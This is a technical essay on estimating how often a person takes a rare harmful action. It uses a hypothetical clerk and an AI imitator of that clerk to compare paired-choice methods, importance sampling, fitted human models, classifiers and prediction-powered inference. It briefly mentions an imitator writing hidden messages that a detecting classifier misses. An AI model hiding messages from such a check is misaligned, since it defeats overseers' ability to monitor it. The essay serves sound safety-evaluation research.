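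People may still follow Luce's rule despite those results, because a choice between two colours gives at most one bit of information, and 30 bits may be too few to find lavender among all the visible colours. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, gave a version of the task to GPT-4, and the paired-choice chain was again the slowest to converge. The slider is faster, but Harrison and colleagues show that it also recovers p^γ.

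Karduni and colleagues compared beliefs inferred from a hundred paired choices with beliefs that people drew directly. The two methods agreed weakly, both on people's best guesses and on how uncertain they were. The correlations for the width of the belief distributions ranged from 0.27 to 0.39. The width matters because it determines how much probability is left for extreme values.

### A game of guessing the next token

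*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) combined human comparisons with importance sampling, much as the company would like to. The experiment tested whether people or language models are better at predicting text from the web. The models were GPT-2 and others of its generation, so the result is dated, but the method is still instructive.

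In a first experiment, 60 people guessed the next token correctly 29 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for GPT-3. But guesses aren't enough to calculate log loss, which requires the probability each person assigned to the true token. Nobody can state probabilities for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and asking about the true token alone would give away the answer.

So they asked 54 people to compare pairs of tokens. Each round showed an extract of up to 120 tokens and two candidates for the next token. One was the actual next token, and the other came from GPT-2-small, a model with 117 million parameters. Players chose one of 11 answers, from 99 percent confidence in one token to 99 percent in the other. Nineteen people finished a set of 40 rounds and 11 finished a set of 80, which gave 1,640 comparisons over 120 contexts.

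Shlegeris and colleagues call the players' distribution h, but these are beliefs about what someone else wrote, so here they are b. Let y be the true next token, and let r(x, y) = b(x)/b(y) be the ratio that a player's answer implies. A player who is 80 percent confident in x gives r = 0.8/0.2 = 4. The probabilities add up to 1, so, as before,

b(y) = 1 / Σ r(x, y), summed over all tokens x.

This sum would take some 50,000 comparisons per context. But it is a sum like any other, and importance sampling can estimate it from a few tokens. If g(x) is the probability that GPT-2-small gives to x, then

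Σ r(x, y) = Σ g(x) · [r(x, y)/g(x)],

which is an average under g. With n tokens drawn from GPT-2-small,

b(y) ≈ 1 / [(1/n) Σ r(xᵢ, y)/g(xᵢ)].

Suppose only three words can follow "Please send the": "invoice", "form" and "goat". A player believes their probabilities are 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, GPT-2-small gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the true word is "invoice". The ratios to "invoice" are 1, 0.65 and 0.0167, and dividing them by the model's probabilities gives 2, 1.625 and 0.167. The average under the model is

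0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1.625 + 0.1 × 0.167 = 1.667,

and 1/1.667 is 0.6, the player's probability for "invoice". The calculation uses only the player's ratios and the model's probabilities.

To reduce the noise, Shlegeris and colleagues multiplied each term by g(y), which gives an estimate of b(y)/g(y) instead. If the player and the model roughly agree, every term is close to 1. Averaging the logarithm of this estimate over contexts gives the difference between the human loss and the model's loss, and adding the model's known loss gives the human loss.

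### Removing the hint

The players know that one of the tokens came from a language model, and this affects their guesses. Suppose a player believes x has probability 0.06 and y has 0.02, but thinks the model would produce x with probability 0.3 and y with probability 0.01. The probability that x is the true token and the model produced y is 0.06 × 0.01 = 0.0006, and the probability of the reverse is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. The player's best estimate of the probability that x is the true token is therefore 0.0006/0.0066, or about 9 percent, but the experimenters want 0.06/0.08, which is 75 percent. A player who thought the model wrote exactly like people would answer 50 percent every time, which would reveal nothing about the probabilities they assign to the tokens.

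The solution is to change the payment. A player who gives probability p to x receives g(x) ln p if x is the true token and g(y) ln(1 − p) if y is. This is the logarithmic scoring rule with weights. A player who thinks the model's distribution is ĝ expects an amount proportional to

b(x) ĝ(y) · ĝ(x) ln p + b(y) ĝ(x) · ĝ(y) ln(1 − p).

Both terms contain ĝ(x)ĝ(y), so this factor can't affect which p is best. What remains is b(x) ln p + b(y) ln(1 − p), which is highest at

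p = b(x) / [b(x) + b(y)].

In the example, the player's best answer is now 75 percent, whatever they believe about the model. The site told players to act as if the second token came at random from all the other tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues question the assumption that people play optimally, and some players found the scoring hard to understand.

### What the game found

The players' estimated perplexity, which rises with log loss, was higher than GPT-2-small's. It stayed higher than the language models' when the researchers repeatedly dropped a random half of the players, so a few bad players can't explain the result.

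The estimates have a known bias in the players' favour, because the importance sampling sum is heavy-tailed. Suppose a player gives the true token y a probability of 0.1, and gives 0.5 to another token that GPT-2-small produces only once in a thousand draws. The full sum of ratios is 1/0.1 = 10, and half of it comes from that token. The game had only about ten draws per context, so 99 percent of the time the token doesn't appear. The sum then comes to about 5, and the player seems to have given the true token a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.1.

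Shlegeris and colleagues tested how large this bias could be by using the same method on language models whose losses they could compute exactly. With about 40 draws per context, the estimated loss was up to 0.5 bits too low. They judged the gap between people and models to be much larger than that, and left the bias out of their error bars.

Poor calibration has the opposite effect. A player who says 99 percent when 80 would be right suffers a large loss whenever the other token is correct. Shlegeris and colleagues say this is probably part of the reason human perplexity is high, along with people being bad at predicting text. Limiting the players to 11 answers may also have made their estimates less accurate. But when the researchers rounded the answers further, the models' perplexity rose significantly and the players' hardly changed, which suggests that the finer differences between the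 players' answers contained little information.

For the company, the most important finding is that predicting text differs from writing it. People wrote the web pages in the game, so the pages are draws from h, the distribution of what people write. Unless poor calibration explains the whole gap, GPT-2-small was closer to h than the players' stated beliefs were, even though people write more coherent text than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a predictor has to cover all the plausible continuations, while a writer needs only one reasonable one. A clerk can therefore write emails without knowing how likely the alternatives were.

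The players were also unfamiliar with the texts, and a colleague who has read the clerk's emails for years would probably do better. But the game pooled everyone's answers as if all the players shared one distribution, and the company wants to know about one particular clerk.

### Reaching one in a million

An answer of 99 percent implies a ratio of 99, the largest the game can record. To measure a ratio of a million, the company would have to chain comparisons. A colleague would compare the most common reply with a rarer one, then that reply with an even rarer one, and so on down to the bad approval. The company would then multiply the ratios.

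Three comparisons can reach a ratio of at most 99³ = 970,299, just short of a million, and four can exceed it. But the result depends heavily on rounding. The table shows chains that cover a true ratio of a million in equal steps, with a colleague who knows every ratio exactly and chooses the nearest permitted answer.

| Steps | True ratio at each step | Correct confidence | Nearest permitted answer | Product of recorded ratios |
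|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 99.0% | 99% | 970,299 |
| 4 | 31.6 | 96.9% | 99% | 96,059,601 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 94.1% | 90% | 59,049 |
| 6 | 10 | 90.9% | 90% | 531,441 |

The three-step chain seems accurate only by luck. Any ratio above about 17 rounds to 99 percent, so a true ratio of a billion could also have produced the same three answers.

Human errors also multiply. If each of four ratios is too high or too low by a factor of two, independently and at random, the product is typically off by a factor of about four. If all four are off in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 16.

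Chains work better with repeated choices than with stated confidence. Suppose people follow Luce's rule but press the wrong button 1 percent of the time. If they compare a common reply directly with one a million times rarer, almost every vote for the rare reply is a slip, and the estimated ratio is about 1 to 99. In a chain of six steps with a ratio of ten each, people should choose the rarer reply 9.09 percent of the time at every step, and with slips they choose it 9.91 percent of the time. Multiplying the six estimated ratios gives about 1 to 565,000, less than twice the true value. Judgement noise of the same size made stated probabilities 10,000 times too high.

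The chain also takes far fewer choices. Estimating a ratio of a million directly to within 10 percent takes about a hundred million choices, as many as the replies needed for counting. The chain of six steps takes about 7,300 choices per step, or 44,000 in all. Multilevel splitting gives a similar reduction, but it requires recreating the clerk's state of mind halfway through an email, and the chain does not.

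The comparisons must be between kinds of reply, such as requests for a bank letter and approvals, not between exact texts. If each character carries one bit of information, adding 100 characters to a text makes it about 10³⁰ times less likely. A particular 200-character request for a letter can therefore be far less likely than a particular 100-character approval, even though the clerk asks for letters 600,000 times as often as they approve. A colleague shown both drafts will compare their meanings and choose the request.

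### What pairs can do in theory

An algorithm can need far fewer samples to test a distribution if it can restrict each draw to two outcomes of its choice. Canonne, Ron and Servedio (2012), in *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples*, motivate this kind of sampling with a human expert who can estimate the relative likelihood of two outcomes. Testing whether an unknown distribution matches a known one takes about √N/ε² ordinary samples, where N is the number of possible outcomes and ε is the largest difference the test may miss in the probability of any set of outcomes. With draws restricted to pairs, it takes at most about log⁴N/ε⁴. For replies of 50 tokens and an ε of 0.1, ignoring constants, the number of draws falls from more than 10¹¹⁹ to around 10¹⁵.

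The company has exactly this problem, with the imitator as the known distribution and the clerk as the unknown one. The two differ by only about 10⁻⁴, the extra probability the imitator gives to bad approvals. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the factor 1/ε⁴ alone is 10¹⁶. Canonne and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can test whether all outcomes are equally likely with many fewer than 1/ε² draws, which here is about a hundred million. Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues (2012) independently studied almost the same model in *On the Power of Conditional Samples in Distribution Testing* and found some properties for which restricted draws hardly help.

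Canonne and colleagues' procedure for comparing two outcomes needs a number of draws proportional to the largest ratio it measures, so a chain of small ratios takes far fewer draws than one large ratio. But a chain requires outcomes with intermediate probabilities. They give an example that has none, in which one outcome has probability 1 − φ and all the others share the tiny remainder φ equally. Comparing two rare outcomes returns each half the time, whatever φ is, and comparing a rare outcome with the common one almost always returns the common one. Estimating the probability of a rare outcome therefore takes at least about 1/φ draws.

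The clerk with four possible replies has the same kind of gap. Two replies are common and the other two are about a million times rarer, with nothing in between. A real clerk has many more replies, including some moderately rare ones, so a chain might exist. The company would have to find a series of replies, each about ten times rarer than the last, and it can check their spacing only by counting how often each appears in its records. With 30,000 recorded replies, it would have to guess the last two steps of a six-step chain.

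Software can be designed to draw from only two options. *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (2023) does this for programs that generate random solutions to logical constraints, by adding a formula to the constraints. There is no comparable way to restrict a clerk to two actions.

### A two-item menu

The colleague's answers in these comparisons are judgements, so even a perfect chain would recover b. To learn about h, the company could change the email software so that, for some requests, the clerk sees only two buttons, one for each reply, and has to press one. The clerk's choices would then be actions rather than judgements about actions. But a clerk with two buttons may not choose the replies in the same proportions as a clerk with an empty reply box.

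The theory assumes that a clerk offered a menu of two replies would choose them in the same proportions as we would see if we let the clerk answer emails normally and threw away every reply except those two. Filtering normal replies this way would save no time, because the company would have to wait for one of the two to occur. A menu avoids the wait by forcing a choice on every email, including those where the clerk would have done something else.

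Suppose 1 percent of the clerk's days are hurried. On a hurried day, the clerk approves an unverified account once in 10,000 emails and sends a bare acknowledgement just as often. On a calm day, the clerk never approves an unverified account and sends a bare acknowledgement once in 100 emails. Suppose the clerk follows Luce's rule exactly every day.

| | Approve | Acknowledge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
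| Filter: normal replies, keeping only these two | 0.000001 | 0.009901 | 1 in 9,901 |
| Menu: the clerk must choose one of the two | 0.005 | 0.995 | 1 in 199 |

On a hurried day, the clerk picks each option on the menu equally often, so the clerk approves in half of 1 percent of all cases. This makes the ratio about 50 times too high. No value of γ can correct the error, because the menu weights hurried days by how often they occur, even though they produce very few of the clerk's normal acknowledgements.

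The error can also go the other way. If the clerk approves unverified accounts only because they don't stop to think of alternatives, a screen with two buttons shows them one. The clerk might then never choose to approve, and the company would conclude that the ratio was zero. A clerk given two bad options might also press neither button and phone a manager. The company would want the clerk to do this, but couldn't use the response to estimate the ratio. Someone would also have to ensure, without the clerk noticing, that approvals in the test paid no real money to fraudsters.

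Luce's rule excludes such effects by assuming that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Sanborn and colleagues note that the rule fits choices between two stimuli but does not seem to extend to larger numbers of alternatives. A person writing an email chooses among more alternatives than anyone could list.

### Preference data as a density

Companies that train language models already collect paired choices on a large scale, by asking people which of two responses is better. A common way to use them is to train a network that gives each response a score s(x), so that people prefer x to y with probability

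1 / (1 + exp[s(y) − s(x)]).

This is Luce's rule with f(x) = exp[s(x)]. If we rescale exp[s(x)] to add up to 1 over all responses, it becomes a probability distribution, and training on preferences amounts to estimating a density. The network can evaluate exp[s(x)] for any response, which is all the self-normalised estimator requires.

This density comes from people choosing the response they thought was better, so it measures what they like, not how often anyone writes it. It therefore can't serve as the human density in the weights. A polite reply in verse could get a higher density than a bad approval even if the clerk never writes verse.

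If the question were changed to "Which reply is the clerk more likely to send?", the density would target the right distribution but would still estimate b^γ. The network also has to score drafts that nobody has compared with anything, by generalising from the pairs it was trained on. Few of those pairs will contain a bad approval unless the company includes them deliberately.

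## What is estimated when a fitted model of people supplies the weights?

A network trained on comparisons is one example of a fitted human model, ĥ, which is any model the company learns from human data and uses in place of h. The company could also fit ĥ directly to the clerk's emails. Either way, it can now compute a numerator for every weight:

estimate = (1/n) Σ [ĥ(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)] 1_A(xᵢ).

### What the estimate converges to

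Under the proposal g, the expected value of each term is

Σ g(x) · [ĥ(x)/g(x)] · 1_A(x) = Σ ĥ(x), summed over the actions in A, = ĥ(A).

By the law of large numbers, the average of n terms converges to ĥ(A) for any g that covers A. The clerk's distribution h appears nowhere in the calculation, so nothing pulls the estimate towards h(A). The total error has two parts:

estimate − h(A) = [estimate − ĥ(A)] + [ĥ(A) − h(A)].

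The first part shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The second doesn't depend on n or on g, so the company can't reduce it by drawing more samples or choosing a better proposal.

Suppose the fitted model gives approval with a note a probability of 0.00008 and approval without comment 0.00002. The proposal from the earlier table gives each of them 0.2, so the weights are 0.0004 and 0.0001, and the estimate converges to 0.2 × 0.0005 = 10⁻⁴. After a million draws, the standard error is about 0.16 percent of the estimate. The clerk's true rate of 10⁻⁶ is more than 600 standard errors from the estimate.

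The usual check on importance sampling is the effective sample size, which *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) gives as n/(1 + variance of the weights) for weights that average 1. The formula uses only the weights, which the company calculates from ĥ, so it measures how well the proposal matches the fitted model. If the company uses ĥ as its own proposal, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is n, its maximum, even if ĥ describes the clerk badly.

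The effective sample size is a poor measure of how accurately importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event, even when the target distribution is correct. With the clerk's true probabilities as the target, it is 58 percent of n for the proposal from the table and 100 percent when the proposal is the clerk's own distribution. Estimating h(A) to within 10 percent takes 240 draws from the first proposal and a hundred million from the second. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) points out that the formula ignores both the sampled points and the function whose average we want. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, conclude that the formula's derivation rests on so many approximations that it is hard to accept even as a reasonable approximation.

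Another safeguard is to mix some of the target into the proposal. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this to estimate the rate of rare language model errors, a setting where researchers can evaluate the target distribution. If a tenth of the draws come from the target, no weight can exceed 10. The company could mix in ĥ in the same way, which would limit ĥ(x)/g(x) but not h(x)/g(x).

Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied how much a missing tail matters when the simulation has no sampling error. They estimated the probability that a sum of many independent quantities exceeds a high threshold, using a distribution cut off where the data might run out. If the true distribution has a heavy tail, the sum usually crosses the threshold because of one very large term. A distribution cut off too early can't produce that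 term, so the estimate misses almost all of the true probability. If the tail is light, as in a normal distribution, many terms each contribute a little, so the cut-off matters much less.

This suggests that fitted models may be adequate for some rare events. The clerk's total typing time over a year could be unusually long because many emails each took slightly longer than usual, and ordinary records would be enough to model that. But a bad approval is a single act, so the model has to get the probability of that act right.

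### When the fitted model is the imitator

The company wants to compare m(A) with h(A) to find out whether the imitator is more dangerous than the clerk. Suppose the company uses the imitator as its fitted model of the clerk, since it is the best one available. The weights become m(x)/g(x), the estimate converges to m(A), and the company ends up comparing m(A) with itself. The imitator therefore passes no matter how often the clerk approves unverified accounts.

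Without realizing it, the company might use a fine-tuned copy of the imitator as ĥ, or train ĥ partly on emails the imitator wrote. Errors that the two models share then cancel in the comparison.

A similar problem can arise in training. In *Imitation with Neural Density Models*, Kim, Jindal and colleagues aimed to keep an agent's behaviour close to an expert's in KL divergence. The expert's density is unknown, so they fitted a density to the expert's demonstrations and rewarded the agent for going where the fitted density is high, with a bonus for variety. If the fitted density is too high somewhere, the agent is rewarded for going there, and a comparison with the same density would count this as good imitation. The benchmark tasks also had their own scores, which provided an independent check, but the company has no such score for h(A).

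### What a second model adds

The company could check the imitator against a second, separately trained model. If one model gives A a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the other 10⁻⁶, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Such a disagreement reveals an error without any new data from the clerk.

Agreement between the models is much weaker evidence. Suppose both models learn from the same 30,000 clean replies. One estimates the rate of bad approvals by adding one imaginary bad approval and one imaginary good reply, which gives 1/30,002, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. The other adds half of each and gets 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. The estimates agree to within a factor of two, but they are 33 and 17 times too high. The models would give the same estimates for any other clerk with 30,000 clean replies, including one who never makes a bad approval. They agree because they use the same number of records and similar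 rules for events absent from those records.

Giving each model half of the records doesn't help, since neither half contains a bad approval. Training the second model on a different clerk's records makes the data independent, but the result is an estimate of the other clerk's rate.

Large language models can share errors even when different companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies and architectures. When one model judged another's answers, it accepted wrong answers that it would also have chosen, so it overrated weaker models.

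These were exam questions, and models may share errors about rare human actions more or less often than they do on exams. Finding out would require an answer key, which for the clerk would have to include h(A). *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), for example, measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases where at least one is wrong, and this can't be calculated without knowing which answers are wrong.

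### How little average fit says about rare actions

The company might defend ĥ by pointing out how well it predicts the clerk's replies in general. We can work out how much this implies about A. Let p = h(A), and let r be the model's probability for A. If we divide all replies into bad approvals and everything else, the KL divergence from the clerk to the model is at least

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − r)].

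Merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence. Merging them into just A and not-A leaves it unchanged if the model's only error is the total probability of A, meaning that the relative frequencies it gives within A and outside it are exactly right.

The imitator in the running example has this kind of error, with p = 10⁻⁶ and r = 10⁻⁴. The first term is 10⁻⁶ × ln 0.01, or −0.0000046, and the second is about 0.0000990. The hundredfold excess therefore adds 0.000094 nats per reply to the expected log loss. Even if the clerk never approved an unverified account, the increase would be only −ln(1 − 10⁻⁴), or 0.0001 nats.

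On 30,000 clean replies, the imitator's total log loss would be about 3 nats worse than a perfect copy's. This makes the records about 20 times more likely under the perfect copy, which is the same evidence that counting gives in the rule of three. But if the log loss is 139 nats per reply, the total is over 4 million nats. An error about how often the clerk writes "Regards" that adds only 0.001 nats per reply would add 30 nats in total and hide the 3-nat difference.

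Underestimates are more dangerous. Suppose the model gives r = 10⁻⁶, and we somehow know that the KL divergence from the clerk to the model is 0.01 nats. The clerk's rate p can be as high as the value that makes the formula equal 0.01. When p is small and r is much smaller, the formula is close to p[ln(p/r) − 1]. At p = 0.00157, the logarithm is 7.36, and 0.00157 × 6.36 is about 0.01. The clerk could therefore make bad approvals about 1,600 times as often as the model predicts.

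| KL divergence from clerk to model, in nats | Highest possible h(A) if the model says 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | 0.0016 |
| 0.001 | 0.00023 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000038 |

To rule out even a tenfold underestimate, the company would need to know that the divergence is below 0.000014 nats. It can't measure the divergence nearly that precisely, because it doesn't know the clerk's entropy.

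Some tests of fit favour models that leave out the tail. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a comparison in which a language model's answers were, on average, more probable under the human distribution than a random person's answers. A model can easily achieve this by always giving the most common answer. With the clerk's four replies, a model that always asks for a bank letter scores 0.6 on this test, while the clerk scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

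*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a common practice of checking simulated people against real ones in one setting and then trusting the simulation in a related setting. The paper argues that such checks can't rule out systematic bias. The clerk's case is especially difficult because the ordinary replies the company can use to check the model provide almost no information about the rare ones.

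### Classifiers that tell the clerk from the imitator

Another approach is to train a classifier to act as the judge whose odds, if exactly right, equal h(x)/m(x). It learns from equal numbers of replies by the clerk and the imitator, and D(x) is again the probability it gives that the clerk wrote reply x. With the usual logarithmic loss, the part of the expected loss that depends on D(x) is

−½ [h(x) ln D(x) + m(x) ln(1 − D(x))].

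This is lowest when h(x)/D(x) = m(x)/(1 − D(x)), and so

D(x) = h(x)/[h(x) + m(x)] and D(x)/[1 − D(x)] = h(x)/m(x).

With the imitator as the proposal, this is the weight the company needs. An ideal classifier would let the company estimate h(A) by averaging over all the imitator's replies, counting each bad approval as D(x)/[1 − D(x)] and every other reply as zero. The only thing training requires from the clerk is samples, which the company has.

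But the classifier has to learn D from those samples. Suppose it can distinguish only bad approvals from other replies. Its best estimate of the ratio for bad approvals is then the fraction of the clerk's sampled replies that are bad approvals, divided by the same fraction for the imitator. The estimate of h(A) multiplies this ratio by the imitator's fraction. If the company uses the same imitator replies in both steps, the imitator's fraction cancels, and the result is the same as counting the bad approvals among the clerk's replies and dividing by the number of replies.

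A classifier that reads the text can do more, but only by assuming that similar replies have similar ratios. With 30,000 replies from each side, we expect three bad approvals from the imitator and none from the clerk. A flexible enough classifier learns that bad approvals always come from the imitator, so D is near zero, and so is the company's estimate of h(A). A less flexible classifier treats a bad approval like the many legitimate approvals it resembles. The clerk and the imitator write legitimate approvals equally often, so D is ½, every weight is 1, and the estimate is m(A), or 10⁻⁴. The true answer lies between these two estimates, and the records give no reason to prefer either classifier.

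*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ratio estimation in several sciences, says that in regions the data don't cover, such models return "extrapolation rather than estimation". It also warns against treating missing data as merely high variance. Capping the largest weights makes the estimate more stable, but it can't supply information about those regions.

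A classifier can also miss a difference even with plenty of data. If it can't detect the hidden messages that Arbital warns about, it gives replies containing them a weight near 1, although no person would have written those replies.

The best-known failure of the classifier method occurs when the two distributions are very different. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this problem the density chasm. A classifier can then be almost perfectly accurate and still estimate the ratio badly, because many values of D close to 0 or 1 fit the samples about equally well. They found that this happens when the KL divergence exceeds about 20 nats. In one test with a single unknown parameter, 10,000 samples from each distribution still gave a poor estimate, and exponentially more data reduced the error only linearly.

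Rhodes and colleagues create intermediate datasets between the two, train a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and multiply the resulting ratios. For text, an intermediate example could take its first part from one source and the rest from the other. This worked much better than a single classifier in their experiments, including some with divergences above 30 nats. But each classifier is trained only on its own pair of datasets and then applied to replies from anywhere in the chain. They did not find this to be a problem, but say it needs more study.

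Telescoping wouldn't help the company much, because the clerk and the imitator are only 0.0001 nats apart overall, and the hundredfold difference between them is confined to one rare set of replies. The intermediate datasets would be made of pieces of the clerk's and the imitator's replies. If the clerk's replies include no bad approvals, the company can't learn from these mixtures how often the clerk would write one.

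Recent work has focused on ratios that can grow without limit, which matter when people do something the imitator hardly ever does. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) notes that most theory assumes a bounded ratio and that the error depends heavily on the tail. *Robust and Sparse Estimation of Unbounded Density Ratio under Heavy Contamination* (2025) reports an experiment with unbounded ratios in which a standard method usually failed but a version that weights the data worked well.

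Sometimes there is no estimate. *Existence of Direct Density Ratio Estimators* (2025) proves that one common method has no solution if the average features of one sample lie outside the range spanned by the other sample. For example, if the clerk's records contain one bad approval and the imitator's sample contains none, the fit keeps improving as the estimated ratio for bad approvals goes to infinity.

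One remedy is to compare the clerk with an equal mixture of the clerk and the imitator. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) recommends this relative ratio because it can't exceed 2 and is less vulnerable to extrapolation errors. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) estimates a similar bounded ratio and then converts it back to the ordinary one. If s is the relative ratio, the ordinary ratio is s/(2 − s), so an error of half a percent that moves s from 1.98 to 1.99 roughly doubles the weight, from 99 to 199.

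### Correcting the model with human samples

The most serious response to these objections is to accept that ĥ is biased and use the clerk's real replies to measure the bias, which is the idea behind prediction-powered inference. In the applications reported in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), intervals based on uncorrected model predictions missed the true value every time. Hullman and colleagues recommend this kind of correction for studies with simulated people.

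Let X be a request, let Y be 1 if the clerk answers it with a bad approval and 0 otherwise, and let f(X) be the fitted model's probability of a bad approval for that request. The company has n requests with the clerk's replies and N other requests without them. The corrected estimate is

(1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)],

where the X̃ⱼ are the requests without replies. The first average is the model's estimate, and the second measures the model's error where the clerk's reply is known. As Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *No Free Lunch*, the result is unbiased for any f, so it estimates h(A) and not ĥ(A).

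Now suppose every request is the same. Then f(X) is always ĥ(A), and the corrected estimate is

ĥ(A) + (1/n) Σ Yᵢ − ĥ(A) = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ.

The model cancels and leaves the plain count. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the model's predictions by a factor λ, but λĥ(A) cancels too.

If requests vary, the model can help by predicting which ones lead to bad approvals. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that with many unlabelled cases, the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about ρ², the squared correlation between the model's prediction f(X) and the human label Y. No asymptotically unbiased estimator can save more labels with the same predictions.

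For rare events, ρ² is usually tiny. Suppose again that one request in a thousand is a forged message, and that the clerk approves one in a thousand of those and makes no other bad approvals. Even a perfect model can only set f to 0.001 for forgeries and 0 for everything else. The variance of f is then about 10⁻⁹ and the variance of Y is about 10⁻⁶, so ρ² is 0.001, and the company would need 99.9 million replies instead of 100 million. In general, a perfect model can't reduce the number of replies by a larger fraction than the clerk's highest rate of bad approvals for any kind of request. It could halve the number only if the clerk wrongly approved some kind of request at least half the time.

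A simple yes-or-no warning does no better. Suppose it flags 90 percent of the requests that the clerk will wrongly approve and one in a thousand of the others. Chen, Guo and Li's formula then gives a saving of 0.08 percent of the replies. The saving would become large only if false alarms were about as rare as bad approvals.

The correction also gives odd results when the clerk's records show no bad approvals. PPI++ chooses λ from the observed correlation between f and Y. If every Y is zero, then λ, the estimate and the usual standard error are all zero, and the company appears to know for certain that the clerk never makes a bad approval. Without λ, the estimate is the average prediction for the unlabelled requests minus the average for the labelled ones, which can be negative. If the 30,000 labelled requests include 36 forgeries instead of the expected 30, the estimated rate is −2 × 10⁻⁷.

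Mani and colleagues show that PPI++ is worse than the plain average when the predictions are too weakly correlated with the truth for the number of labels available. They also find that using the same labels to choose λ and compute the estimate can make the intervals too narrow.

Prediction-powered methods can greatly reduce the number of human labels needed when failures are common and labelling is the main expense. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses one to estimate the probability of failures that testers have not yet seen. At a tolerance of 0.1, the method needed 896 human-checked labels on average, compared with 3,045 for a method that used perfect labels throughout, though it had to evaluate more sessions. That tolerance is 100,000 times the clerk's rate. The sessions were also available for labelling, whereas the company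 would have to wait for the clerk to write millions of replies.

The company could use the fitted model to decide which requests to send the clerk. This is importance sampling over requests, whose frequencies the company can estimate from its logs. If it sent only forgeries, it would need about 100,000 replies to estimate the clerk's approval rate for them to within 10 percent, a thousandth of what it would need with ordinary requests. That would still take four years at 100 a day, and the clerk would soon notice. The company would also learn nothing about bad approvals of requests that the model rates as safe, and its only evidence about those would still be its 30,000 clean replies.

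## How have fitted models of people held up on rare actions?

The clerk is invented, but researchers in several fields have used fitted models of real people to compute importance weights, or have tested whether such models behave like the people they were fitted to. Much of this work is from before 2025, and its models are small by current standards. Newer models learn from more data, but testing them on rare actions still requires knowing how often people take those actions.

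### Drivers who cut in

Engineers who test automated cars want to know how often one would crash in ordinary traffic. Measuring this on public roads takes too long, since American drivers cover about 530,000 miles per police-reported crash and 99 million per fatal one. In a simulation, engineers can make the surrounding drivers more dangerous than usual, then weight the results back to normal traffic. The numerator of each weight is a density of human driving.

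*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) studied crashes in which a human driver cuts in front of an automated car. In a Michigan field study, 98 cars with cameras had recorded 403,581 lane changes, and in 173,692 of them the gap was closing. Zhao and colleagues described each of these by the speed of the car cutting in, the gap behind it, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. They took the speeds directly from the records. They fitted curves to the inverses of the gap and the time to collision, so that the most dangerous lane changes lie in the tail.

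They compared 17 kinds of curve for the gap and chose a Pareto curve. For the time to collision, Pareto and exponential curves scored within 0.23 percent of each other on the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, and they chose the exponential for simplicity. They also found that the time to collision affects crashes more than the gap does, so the crash rate depends mostly on the curve they chose for simplicity.

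That choice can matter a great deal. An exponential curve with a mean of 1 gives a 37 percent chance of exceeding the mean, and a Pareto curve with the same mean and a shape parameter of 0.1 gives 35 percent. The chance of exceeding 14 times the mean is 0.8 in a million under the exponential and 84 in a million under the Pareto. With tens of thousands of lane changes, a statistician could use ordinary driving alone to tell these two curves apart. But no amount of ordinary driving can rule out a curve that matches the exponential up to the most dangerous recorded lane change and falls more slowly beyond it.

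A 0.23 percent difference in BIC can also be large. BIC grows with the total log loss, so for 50,000 lane changes at one nat each, BIC would be about 100,000. A 0.23 percent difference would then be 230, and statisticians usually count a difference of 10 as very strong evidence. The percentage also depends on the units of measurement, because log loss does.

Zhao and colleagues report that their method needed about 2,800 times fewer miles than ordinary driving to estimate the rate of conflicts (near misses), 11,700 times fewer for crashes and 18,600 times fewer for injuries. Importance sampling accounts for only part of this reduction. For conflicts, it cut the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The rest came from leaving out the driving between lane changes.

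When the method was checked against direct simulation, the two estimates of the conflict rate converged. But the direct simulation drew its lane changes from the same fitted curves, so this was a good test of the sampler but didn't test the curves. Weights computed from the fitted curves make the estimate converge to the conflict rate those curves imply, whether or not people drive that way.

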